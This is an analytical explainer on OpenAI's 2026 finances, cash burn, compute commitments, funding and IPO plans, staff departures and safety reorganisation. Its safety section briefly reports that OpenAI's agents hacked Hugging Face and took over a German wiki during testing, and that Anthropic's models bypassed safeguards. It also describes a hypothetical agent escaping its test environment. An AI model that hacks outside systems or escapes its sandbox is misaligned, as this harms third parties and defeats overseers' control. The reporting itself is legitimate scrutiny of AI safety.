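| 2025 | 13.07 | 34.0 | 20.9 | – | 38.5 | 8 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.7 | 15.0 | 9.3 | – | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | 19.0 | 12.3 | 10.1 | – | – |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | 23.5 | 13.5 | 10.9 | – | – |

The quarterly costs are revenue plus the operating loss. "Cash burned" is the cash a company spends minus the cash its business brings in, not counting new money it raises. A dash means there is no reported figure.

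OpenAI had operating losses of about $35 billion in the first nine months of 2026, two-thirds more than in all of 2025. Its revenue over the same period was $22.4 billion.

OpenAI's largest expense in 2025 was research and development, including training its models, at $19.2 billion. It spent another $5.7 billion on sales and marketing. Delivering its services cost $7.5 billion, less than customers paid for them. About half of its total costs, $17.2 billion, were payments to Microsoft, mostly for computing.

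OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to deliver its services, was 39% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33% a year earlier but below the 43% for 2025 as a whole. The first-quarter margin left about $2.2 billion to cover all other expenses, while research alone cost $8.6 billion.

### Why was the 2025 net loss larger than costs minus revenue?

OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue by $20.9 billion in 2025, but its net loss was $38.5 billion. Most of the difference was a non-cash accounting charge.

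Before the reorganisation of October 2025, investors in OpenAI held rights that could later turn into shares, rather than ordinary shares. As 赵 explained in *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, American accounting rules treat such rights as a debt, and the company has to record a loss when they become more valuable.

Suppose an investor has the right to a tenth of a company worth $100 million, and the company records this as a debt of $10 million. If its value then rises to $300 million, the debt becomes $30 million and the company reports a $20 million loss, although it has paid nothing.

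| OpenAI in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue minus costs | −20.92 |
| Higher value of investors' rights | −41.55 |
| Interest and other items | +2.12 |
| Total loss | −60.35 |
| Share of the loss assigned to other owners | +21.82 |
| Net loss of OpenAI itself | −38.53 |

OpenAI assigned part of the loss to "noncontrolling" owners, meaning outside investors who own part of a business that another company controls. Where's Your Ed At found a similar deduction in the 2024 accounts but could not establish exactly what it represented.

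People familiar with the accounts told the Financial Times that the charge would not recur once the reorganisation was complete. But OpenAI's net loss for the first quarter of 2026 included about $12.4 billion of the same kind of charge.

The same people put the "actual" loss for 2025 at about $8 billion, which also leaves out share-based pay and the computing that OpenAI obtained with credits from Microsoft. Leaving out that computing makes the business look cheaper to run than it was, because OpenAI used it and will have to pay cash for the same amount once the credits are gone. The operating loss of $20.9 billion is the best of the three figures for judging the business, since it includes those costs and excludes the revaluation.

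### Is OpenAI losing less?

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, but its revenue grew faster, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion. Its loss per dollar of revenue therefore fell from about $1.50 to $1.09.

The loss grew even as the ratio of costs to revenue improved, because revenue grew faster than costs in percentage terms but not in dollars. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion, while costs, on the same adjusted basis, rose by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue therefore came with about $1.24 of extra costs. The ratio improved because that was less than the second-quarter average of $2.51 in costs per dollar of revenue, but the loss will shrink only when the extra costs fall below $1 for each extra dollar of revenue.

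The improvement is also measured from an unusually bad quarter. Pay in shares came to a little over $2.3 billion in the first quarter. Without it, the operating loss would have been about $7 billion, or $1.23 per dollar of revenue. The improvement from $1.23 to $1.09 is modest.

The adjusted losses seem to exclude mainly share-based pay. They are smaller than the full operating losses by $2.2 billion in the second quarter and $2.6 billion in the third, and both differences are close to the amount of share awards in the first quarter. With the excluded costs included, OpenAI lost $1.35 per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, compared with $1.60 in 2025.

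### Why is a loss not the same as cash spent?

In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion but burned only $3.7 billion in cash. Pay in shares accounts for $2.3 billion of the gap. Such gaps can also come from credits, customers paying a year in advance, and bills that are not yet due.

A company can also spend more cash in a year than its accounts record as a cost. If it pays $5 billion for equipment that it will use for five years, its cash falls by $5 billion immediately, but its accounts show a cost of only $1 billion a year.

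OpenAI's cash spending accelerated after the spring. In February it forecast that it would burn $25 billion in 2026. By the start of December it expected to burn $45 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so the new forecast implies an average of almost $14 billion in each of the other three quarters, more than its adjusted operating loss in either the second or the third quarter.

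杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* that the main reasons were large computing contracts and hardware development. The hardware includes OpenAI's own AI chip, code-named Jalapeno, and the consumer device.

The increase is less alarming over two years. OpenAI now expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, down from an earlier forecast of $57 billion. Its total forecast burn for 2026 and 2027 has risen only from $82 billion to $85 billion, which suggests that OpenAI is mostly spending the money sooner. However, the new forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue will triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If revenue reached only $80 billion and OpenAI spent as planned, it would burn $65 billion.

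### How much computing has OpenAI promised to buy?

Totals range from about $600 billion to more than $1 trillion because they were published at different times and do not all include the same things.

| Total | What it describes |
|---|---|
| About $600 billion | Planned spending on AI infrastructure up to 2030 |
| $665 billion | Agreements with cloud companies at the end of 2025, up to 2030 |
| About $750 billion | OpenAI's estimate, from earlier in 2026, of what its computing deals will cost up to 2030 |
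| $1.15 trillion | An older sum of the announced values of deals, some of which run past 2030 |

The $665 billion is the best guide to what OpenAI has bound itself to pay, because OpenAI disclosed it to shareholders as purchase commitments. OpenAI can change a spending plan without asking anyone, but 龙 notes that it would owe this money even if demand for AI disappointed. The contract terms are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI could delay, resell or cancel, or what penalties it would pay.

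Most of these commitments do not appear as debts on OpenAI's balance sheet. A bakery that agrees to buy $1,000 of flour every month for five years has committed to spending $60,000, but it owes the mill nothing until the flour arrives. Its accounts may show almost no debt even though it has little freedom to cut its spending.

OpenAI cut back its plans at one point, but they seem to have grown again. Quartz gave the $600 billion figure in June. Dina links to a September article about a July presentation by OpenAI, whose web address contrasts $856 billion of compute with a "600bn reset". If the two amounts cover the same years and kinds of spending, OpenAI had added more than $250 billion to the reduced plan by July. A signed commitment of $665 billion would also make it hard to keep the total to $600 billion, unless suppliers agreed to change their contracts or the plan left out part of the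 cost.

The payments will have to rise steeply. OpenAI's total cash spending in 2026, including salaries, is about $80 billion, based on revenue of $35 billion and a cash burn of $45 billion. Even if all of that had gone towards the $665 billion, OpenAI would have to pay an average of $146 billion a year from 2027 to 2030. Its forecasts for 2027 imply total spending of about $145 billion, so most of the growth would come after 2027.

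The July presentation projected that OpenAI would burn $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the $45 billion for 2026 leaves $233 billion for the following four years. 박 (2026) reports in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* that OpenAI had more than $130 billion in cash at the end of the third quarter. That would cover roughly three years at the pace expected for 2027 but leave OpenAI about $100 billion short by 2030. The company therefore has time, but it still depends on investors or lenders.

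### Which targets did OpenAI miss?

*OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was well above its internal target of $10 billion. The company did less well against its targets in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* mentioned a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed internal revenue targets. OpenAI also reached a billion weekly users about seven months late.

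Whether OpenAI's 2026 revenue counts as a success depends on the target. OpenAI told investors that it expected $35 billion for the year, about 16% more than its previous forecast. But it had also said it hoped to triple its 2025 revenue, to about $39 billion. Managers often set internal targets higher than the forecasts they give investors, so a company can beat its forecast and still miss its internal target.

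The Journal also reported that Altman and Friar disagreed about when the company should go public. Axios gave no details. Other reports from June are consistent with a disagreement but do not prove one. Lawyers and bankers were preparing for a listing as early as the autumn, while Friar had told some associates that the company was aiming for 2027. By August, Friar was telling the whole staff that the company planned to list in 2027.

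### Who has been paying for the losses?

Investors promised OpenAI $122 billion in March 2026, the largest private funding round on record. Reports of its valuation differ because some give the value before the new money ($730 billion) and others the value after it ($852 billion).

OpenAI did not receive all of the money at once. Its cash and securities grew from $40 billion at the end of December to just over $73 billion at the end of March, even though it burned $3.7 billion in between, so it must have taken in about $37 billion, less than a third of the round. Later payments would help explain how OpenAI had more than $130 billion by September despite its growing cash burn.

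In September OpenAI sought another $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Demand was too low, and by the end of October it had lowered its target to about $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). It secured $11 billion in the first part of the round but had to give investors more time to commit the rest. One financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients was interested and that OpenAI had used "lots of arm twisting" on existing investors, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026).

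*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors complained that OpenAI's finances were hard to understand and that it was burning cash too quickly. Investors could now also buy shares in Anthropic, which had more revenue and much smaller losses. One investor in both companies called OpenAI "the biggest loser" from Anthropic's stock market listing.

Some of this affected AI companies in general. Landymore points out that their shares had been falling, partly because investors feared new regulation after the midterm elections. OpenAI was also asking for a valuation of $1.25 trillion, 47% higher than the one investors had accepted in March. Their reluctance shows that they doubted this price, but many of them might have bought shares at a lower one.

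OpenAI plans to borrow money, which is the main alternative to selling shares. But no major agency has given the company a credit rating, Dina reported, which makes loans expensive. Lenders also worry more than shareholders do about whether a company can make regular payments, and OpenAI's business does not yet bring in enough cash to make any.

### When will OpenAI go public?

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 8, 2026. A confidential filing lets the American regulator review a company's accounts before the public sees them, and the company can still decide not to list. OpenAI said at the time that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

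In late June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027 to list its shares. According to Quartz's summary, advisers gave Altman a choice between a later listing at $1 trillion and an earlier one at a lower price. Altman refused to consider less than $1 trillion, which was $148 billion more than OpenAI's value after the March round.

The fall in SpaceX's share price worried the advisers. Elon Musk's company had raised more than $85 billion in its listing that month, but within a week its shares fell from a peak of $202 to $153. OpenAI had not yet met investors to prepare for a listing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn*.

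The delay hurt SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that has committed about $65 billion to OpenAI. SoftBank's shares fell by more than 12% in a day. It had borrowed $40 billion to pay for its investment and must repay the loan in March 2027. A listing before then would have made its OpenAI shares easier to sell or to use as security for a new loan.

Friar, who gave staff the 2027 date in August, called the listing "another fundraise" and said the money from March gave the company flexibility about the timing. That money did allow OpenAI to pay its bills for some time, but the company went back to investors for $30 billion only a month later.

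Brockman said in November that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027. In early December the Financial Times reported that it was now planning for the first half of that year. Two investors told the newspaper that the shares might have to be sold at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improved quickly. Investors who paid the higher price in the latest round would then start with a loss, which helps explain why that round was hard to complete.

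### Did OpenAI's revenue fall from $70 billion to $50 billion?

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, $20 billion less than the company had previously signalled. Landymore compared the figure with what OpenAI had told investors a month before, and later called the difference a "plummet". The two figures almost certainly describe different dates, so the difference does not show that revenue collapsed.

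The $50 billion was OpenAI's pace at the end of September. Dina links to an October article whose URL gives $50 billion for September and $70 billion for the end of the year, which suggests that $70 billion was a forecast for December.

OpenAI's actual annualised revenue could not have been $70 billion in late summer. That pace would mean $5.8 billion in a single month, more than half of its revenue for the third quarter. CNBC also reported in August that the annualised figure had only recently passed $40 billion.

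Those two annualised figures fit well with quarterly revenue of $10 billion. Dividing each by twelve gives approximate revenue for August and September, and subtracting both months from the quarter's total gives July's.

| 2026 | Revenue that month | Multiplied by twelve |
|---|---|---|
| July | $2.5 billion | $30 billion |
| August | $3.3 billion | $40 billion |
| September | $4.2 billion | $50 billion |
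| Whole quarter | $10 billion | – |

Friar's August slides support the estimate for July. They showed annualised revenue up 35% since the start of the quarter, which means revenue was about $30 billion a year when the quarter began.

OpenAI could have given a lower figure from the same sales. Multiplying the quarter's revenue by four gives $40 billion, while multiplying the revenue from a good week at the end of September by 52 might have given more than $50 billion. OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates its figure, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

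The critics still have a point, because what OpenAI told investors in September is not public, and the company may not have made clear that $70 billion was a forecast. Investors who mistook that figure for the current pace would have thought the business was 40% larger than it was, while OpenAI was asking them for $30 billion.

### Why did sales growth stall?

The Wall Street Journal reported on December 3 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. It had not grown for two months and was almost 20% below the company's internal target.

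This target matches the disputed forecast. OpenAI would have had to grow by about 12% a month to get from $50 billion at the end of September to $70 billion at the end of December. At that rate, it would have reached $62.6 billion by the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% less than that. The match could be a coincidence, but it supports the view that $70 billion was the year-end goal.

Consumers and companies had both spent less than OpenAI expected, according to the Journal's sources, who blamed the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of the model and preferred one of Anthropic's for coding, but praised its ability to operate a computer. Forlini also mentions new models from Google and Amazon. One disappointing model could plausibly explain a two-month pause in growth, in which case the next good model should restore it. But growth may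 not return if customers have found cheaper products that are good enough.

OpenAI replied that its annualised enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter, that advertising was growing rapidly and that it was finding new business in areas such as cybersecurity. The enterprise figure is not evidence against the report, because the third quarter ended before the slowdown began. The growth in advertising is more recent, but ads still provide only about 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

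The pause will have little effect on the results for 2026. Three months at $50 billion a year bring in $12.5 billion, close to OpenAI's forecast of almost $13 billion for the fourth quarter. With the first three quarters, that makes $34.9 billion for the year, just under the $35 billion OpenAI promised.

The 2027 forecast is at much greater risk of being missed. To bring in $105 billion that year, OpenAI would have to average $8.75 billion a month, more than twice its November pace. If its annualised revenue began the year at $50 billion and grew by the same amount every month, it would have to reach about $160 billion by December.

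### What is "time-discounted revenue"?

On the day the Journal published its report, Brockman told staff in a memo that OpenAI's main measure would now be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of weekly users. Bloomberg reported the memo on December 4. Brockman had probably been preparing the memo for some time, so the Journal's report is unlikely to have prompted it, but OpenAI's managers must have known about the slow sales.

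Discounting means valuing money less the longer it takes to arrive, as 凤凰网 explained. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $110 received in a year is worth $100 today. To find what a future amount is worth today, a company divides it by 1.10 once for each year it has to wait.

Suppose OpenAI has to choose between a new Codex feature that would bring in $100 million in a year and a new consumer product that would bring in $200 million in four years.

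| Discount rate | Codex feature, today's value | Consumer product, today's value | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $91 million | $137 million | Consumer product |
| 30% | $77 million | $70 million | Codex feature |

The choice depends on the rate, which published accounts of the memo do not include. Brockman's other instructions suggest that it is high. He wrote that "two years is an eternity in AI" and that most projects should aim for results within about six months.

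Brockman called the number of weekly users a "proxy metric", because the company still has to turn users into revenue. Under the new measure, a free user is worth what they may later pay for a subscription plus what advertisers will pay to reach them. Many free users in poorer countries would be worth very little, even if ChatGPT were useful to them. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI still plans to increase its weekly users.

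The memo, quoted in Neely's (2026) *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, also warned that OpenAI would sometimes build new features for "people and companies who can pay" before offering them to everyone. OpenAI had already done this with dots, its personal agents. Neely, a consultant, noted that the free and cheap versions would stay and only the order would change.

Revenue is a risky goal for a company that loses money, because it doesn't account for costs. For example, one agent might earn $100 million and use $120 million worth of computing, while another might earn $80 million and use $20 million worth. A team that looked only at revenue would choose the first, which would lose $20 million, over the second, which would make $60 million.

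Brockman tried to deal with this by linking revenue to efficiency. He wrote that the less computing OpenAI wastes, the more it can devote "to revenue-generating purposes" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). Since OpenAI has a limited number of chips, a team that followed this advice would compare how much revenue each project earns from the same amount of computing. The cheaper agent in the example earns $4 for every dollar of computing, and the other earns 83 cents. But the comparison would leave out salaries, marketing and the training of new models.

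The measure would probably have counted against Sora from the start, and it favours advertising, which can bring in revenue within weeks. Brockman made exceptions for some long-term projects, including using AI to develop drugs. He also promised steady investment in OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models, which he expected to be the main source of revenue over the next two years.

Brockman told staff to accept pressures that make a business more disciplined and resist those that "get in the way of the mission". He presented the change as preparation for becoming a public company, whose shareholders would examine its results every quarter.

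## What did the narrowing mean for staff, research and safety work?

At least a dozen senior people left OpenAI in 2026. The company also broke up its science group, moved the Sora researchers to robotics and twice changed who was responsible for safety. The changes to science and Sora followed from the decision to make fewer products. It is less clear whether the safety changes did too, because OpenAI had been dissolving safety teams since 2024, long before it closed Sora.

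### Who could get chips for research?

Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January after nearly seven years. Tworek had helped build GPT-4 and OpenAI's first coding models, and had most recently run the team for models that reason through hard problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. OpenAI still needed that work for Codex, so it was not a side project.

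Tworek now wanted to study continuous learning, hoping to build models that could keep learning without forgetting. A language model normally stops learning when its training ends, and teaching it something new can damage what it already knows. People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders refused requests for more staff and computing power, which led to a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The newspaper's report, republished by The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), adds that Pachocki thought OpenAI's existing approach was more promising. So the two also disagreed about the science, though with enough computing power OpenAI could have tried both approaches.

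Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing credits. Those who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. The teams behind Sora and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected, although other researchers had been surprised by how many chips Sora used. Video takes so much computation that a team can have a large share and still run short.

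Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still received "the majority of our compute and investment". According to OpenAI's financial accounts, research and development did make up about 56% of its costs in 2025 and 57% in the first quarter of 2026. But those figures include training the next model for ChatGPT and Codex, so they do not show how much was left for ideas like Tworek's.

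The Financial Times named two others who had left over the change in strategy, but their reasons seem to have been different. Andrea Vallone, who worked on protecting users who became attached to ChatGPT, went to Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter said her mission at OpenAI was "impossible". The economist Tom Cunningham suggested that OpenAI's economic research was turning into promotion.

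### The three departures of April 17

Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles and Srinivas Narayanan announced on April 17, 2026 that they were leaving OpenAI. Weil had joined nearly two years earlier and had been chief product officer before taking over OpenAI for Science, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). Peebles had led Sora. Narayanan was chief technology officer for business applications.

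Weil and Peebles had lost most of what they were running. Narayanan's case is different, because OpenAI was putting more money and people into business products. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* described all three exits as part of a two-year pattern of departures that had left only two of OpenAI's 11 co-founders at the company.

OpenAI for Science had developed Prism, an AI tool for scientific research. TechCrunch's *Kevin Weil and Bill Peebles exit OpenAI* counted the group among the "side quests" that OpenAI was cutting. Quartz (2026) reported that a spokesperson described the change as moving the group's work into the model, product and infrastructure teams, and that Prism was to become part of Codex.

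There is a practical case for this, because a biologist analysing an experiment and a programmer fixing a fault both need an agent that can read files, run code and check the result. Improvements to Codex should therefore help both. But OpenAI no longer has a separate group to ask for chips on behalf of scientists, and inside Codex their requests compete with those of companies that may pay much more. Science remains in OpenAI's plans, since Brockman's December memo on revenue made an exception for using AI to develop drugs.

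The Sora researchers had a clearer scientific reason to move. A model that generates realistic video has to predict what happens when, for example, a hand pushes a cup towards the edge of a table. A robot could use such predictions to compare several movements before making one. The predictions would need to be accurate even in small details that a viewer of a Sora clip might not notice. OpenAI would also need fewer chips, because researchers can train and test such a model without making videos for hundreds of thousands of people every day.

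Peebles, the best-known leader of the robotics work, left within four weeks. Neither the robotics work nor the science work has a simple public measure of success like Sora's downloads. Progress in science may also be hard to recognise if it reaches users as a better version of Codex.

### Later departures

Barret Zoph left OpenAI in late 2024 for Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and came back in January 2026 with two colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Simo said the hires had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Zoph became head of enterprise sales but left again in June (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*). He was one of three business-side leaders, with Narayanan and Dresser, who left between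 April and August, although business customers were supposed to be the priority.

Lightcap announced on August 11 that he was leaving after eight years. 龙's *OpenAI内部动荡加剧* (2026) pointed out that Lightcap, Weil and Joshua Achiam had all moved to new or vaguely defined posts before they left. Achiam, for example, had become "chief futurist".

OpenAI and people close to it have explained the departures in several ways:

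- Altman put them down to fast growth, according to Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*.
- OpenAI described the summer's exits as part of streamlining the company before its IPO, according to 凤凰网's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report.
- A source told Axios that OpenAI was finally clearing out leaders who had performed badly.

Money may also have made it easier for people to leave jobs they no longer enjoyed. OpenAI had recently bought back shares from employees, and two former employees told Forlini that many people had made about $10 million. Simo's reason was health, so not every exit was a protest against the strategy.

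OpenAI had reorganised itself five or six times by mid-August, and several people told the Financial Times that staff were frustrated. OpenAI replied that it worked at an unusual pace and was not afraid to change its structure.

### Who is in charge of safety?

When Altman gave up direct oversight of safety and security in March 2026, safety went to Chen and security to Brockman, according to SiliconSnark's *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (2026). SiliconSnark is a commentary blog and got Chen's title wrong, but Chen's reorganisation of the safety teams four months later supports its claim about him.

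In July Chen told staff that these teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Chen wrote that safety work needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

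According to OpenAI, safety staff now report to a research leader, and the company wants them involved sooner. Chen does not say in the published part of the memo whether they can stop a launch.

Suppose a new agent sometimes escapes from its test environment. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training it might notice in March and help change the training. A separate team might not see the agent until May, when fixing it would delay a June release. But if one manager is responsible for both the release and the safety tests, the researchers have to persuade someone who also wants to release on time. Critics similarly told The Next Web that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product.

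When OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024, before the narrowing, several safety experts told The Information that separating the team from other researchers might have been a mistake because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Superalignment was one of four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved or reportedly split up.

| Team | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI far more capable than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
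| AGI Readiness | Preparing for artificial general intelligence | It ended in October 2024, when its leader resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping AI in line with human interests | OpenAI moved its members to other jobs in February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models could cause catastrophic harm | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI split it up in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes |

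OpenAI confirmed the reassignments in TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*. It denied disbanding Preparedness, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Financial Times had reported that senior employees now handled biological, cyber and other risks from within existing teams. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement, if OpenAI regards these dispersed employees as a team. Preparedness's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, moved to studying AI that can improve itself.

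### The autumn dispute over safety

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity" by the start of October. OpenAI had reportedly known for months that its agents had taken over a German wiki, but disclosed it only after outside researchers did. It has conceded that it needs clearer disclosure standards.

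Some employees had warned in emails that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

David Robinson, who had led the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3. Robinson called former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", a method that becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026)). Robinson thought OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care, and that AI companies needed the rigour of nuclear plants. OpenAI answered that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12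 launch reports quits* (2026)).

That week OpenAI also fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". They had allegedly shared the information with an outside safety organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact when METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three later disputed OpenAI's explanation and alleged that it had fired them after they raised safety concerns (dpa-AFX, *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns*, 2026).

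The firings are weak evidence of commercial pressure until the public knows what the researchers shared. Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could have good reasons to keep secret. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said that California law protects employees who go to the government or complain internally, but probably not those who go to a private group. He added that this lack of protection would not by itself make the firings right.

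Altman responded to the wider criticism in September by saying, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), that safety must come before business. He also told Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, that there was no rush to list the company. In a Vanity Fair interview published on October 5, he said OpenAI was ready to accept slower revenue growth than it could achieve. Asked what would happen if the share price fell, he replied, "Then it falls." Two months later, Brockman made revenue the company's main measure.

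### Did fewer products help research and safety?

In principle, the narrowing should have helped safety research. Every product needs its own safety work, and OpenAI no longer has to catch deepfakes in Sora or keep children out of an adult mode. It could have given the time and chips it saved to safety researchers.

The limited evidence suggests that most of the chips went elsewhere. OpenAI planned to use Sora's computing power for work with more economic value, and it was still short of chips after Sora closed. The remaining products also need more safety work, because an agent can do more damage than a video app.

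But that does not mean the narrowing made OpenAI less safe. Jan Leike, who helped lead Superalignment, wrote when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Both complaints came before the narrowing, and before OpenAI launched Sora's app or Atlas.

Anthropic's models also bypassed safeguards and hacked other systems, although the company had focused on business customers all along. This suggests that the hacks had more to do with how capable the agents had become than with OpenAI's change of strategy. Commercial pressure may also have contributed, since both companies were racing to sell such agents.

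The News International reported that OpenAI was pausing training when Robinson resigned, which is some evidence for Altman's claim that safety can slow the business down. A pause is more convincing than a promise in an interview because it delays models that OpenAI could sell, but how much this pause slowed the business depends on how long it lasted and which models it covered.

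## Which explanation fits the pattern best?

A shortage of chips and competition from Anthropic explain most of what OpenAI did in 2026. The shortage forced the company to choose between products, and Anthropic's success made coding the obvious choice. Poor planning is a better explanation than either for why OpenAI had started so many projects, and why it bought a talk show about three weeks after Simo warned staff about side quests. The coming IPO probably mattered less in the spring than many reporters assumed.

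### Which of the changes were pivots?

Journalists have called almost every change at OpenAI a pivot. Management researchers use the word more carefully but disagree about what it means. *Pivoting in Business and Entrepreneurship*, a review of 66 articles from leading journals, found five ways of understanding it.

In *What is a pivot?*, Kirtley and O'Mahony (2023) examined 93 decisions about whether to change strategy at seven young energy companies. The companies changed course only when new information contradicted or expanded what their managers believed. Each change dropped or added one part of the strategy. Kirtley and O'Mahony define a pivot as the new direction that results when a company makes several such changes and shifts its activities, resources and attention.

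Kirtley told Knowledge at Wharton that the companies kept their strategy in 72 of the 93 decisions. One company made 18 decisions as it moved from selling a product in several industries to providing a service in just one, and for six months it had no defined product.

By this definition, no single change, including closing Sora, was a pivot. OpenAI has not explained its decisions in these terms, so the beliefs attributed to it below are inferences from its actions.

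| Change | Kind | Belief that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | Closure | People would keep coming back to a feed of AI videos |
| Instant Checkout | Closure, though agents could pay in shops from November | Shops would connect their checkouts to ChatGPT |
| Atlas | Absorption | An agent should work in a browser of its own |
| Prism, the tool for scientists | Absorption | Researchers needed a separate product |
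| Adult mode | Postponement with no new date | OpenAI could keep children out |
| Consumer device | Postponement | None |
| Codex for office work | Addition | Expanded: a coding agent could do other jobs too |

The last row resembles a case in Kirtley's study. The founders of one company at first said their "microchip technology" would change the world. After they found a way to build a product without the chip, they began to say "core technology" instead and added a second product. Similarly, OpenAI introduced Codex as a tool for programmers and by June was presenting it as a tool for everyone.

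Together the changes amount to a pivot. OpenAI moved chips, staff and executives' attention to Codex and business customers, who came to provide most of its revenue. The pivot started before Simo's speech in March. In February OpenAI had launched Frontier and hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent OpenClaw, a move Axios described as a signal of the turn towards agents.

But OpenAI changed which customers it put first without giving up the others. The technology writer Om Malik wrote in the spring that OpenAI was "quietly pivoting" to developers and business users. The software developer Manton Reece (Reece, 2026) disagreed, because OpenAI was still planning a consumer device. Reece has a point, since OpenAI also has an advertising business and a free version of ChatGPT.

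The definition also comes from companies that had nothing for sale when Kirtley first met them. Wexler and Oberlander (2024) argue in *Strategic pivoting* that large organisations find it harder to change direction because past decisions keep pushing them the same way. OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so it could not have dropped its old business as easily as a startup with no customers.

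### Was OpenAI short of chips?

Brockman gave this explanation most clearly in September 2026, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, published in the newsletter Stratechery. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, asked whether OpenAI was just "veering back and forth". Brockman replied that the technology was advancing so fast, and OpenAI was so short of compute, that "you've got to focus". He gave the example of Sora, which he called amazing technology that OpenAI could not prioritize.

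Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the other leading AI developers did not have enough processing power for both research and products.

If the shortage was the main reason for the cuts, we would expect OpenAI to have dropped products that used many chips and earned little, and kept those that used few. Sora and the device both fit this pattern. Atlas is not evidence either way, because the browser ran on the user's computer, and a question typed into its sidebar needed about as much computing as the same question in the ChatGPT app. Processing a payment in Instant Checkout needed almost no computing.

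Even Sora's closure is weaker evidence for a chip shortage than it appears, since OpenAI might have closed a shrinking app anyway. Suppose a company short of chips would close such an app nine times out of ten, and a company with plenty of chips would do so six times out of ten. The closure would then raise the odds of the chip-shortage explanation by only half.

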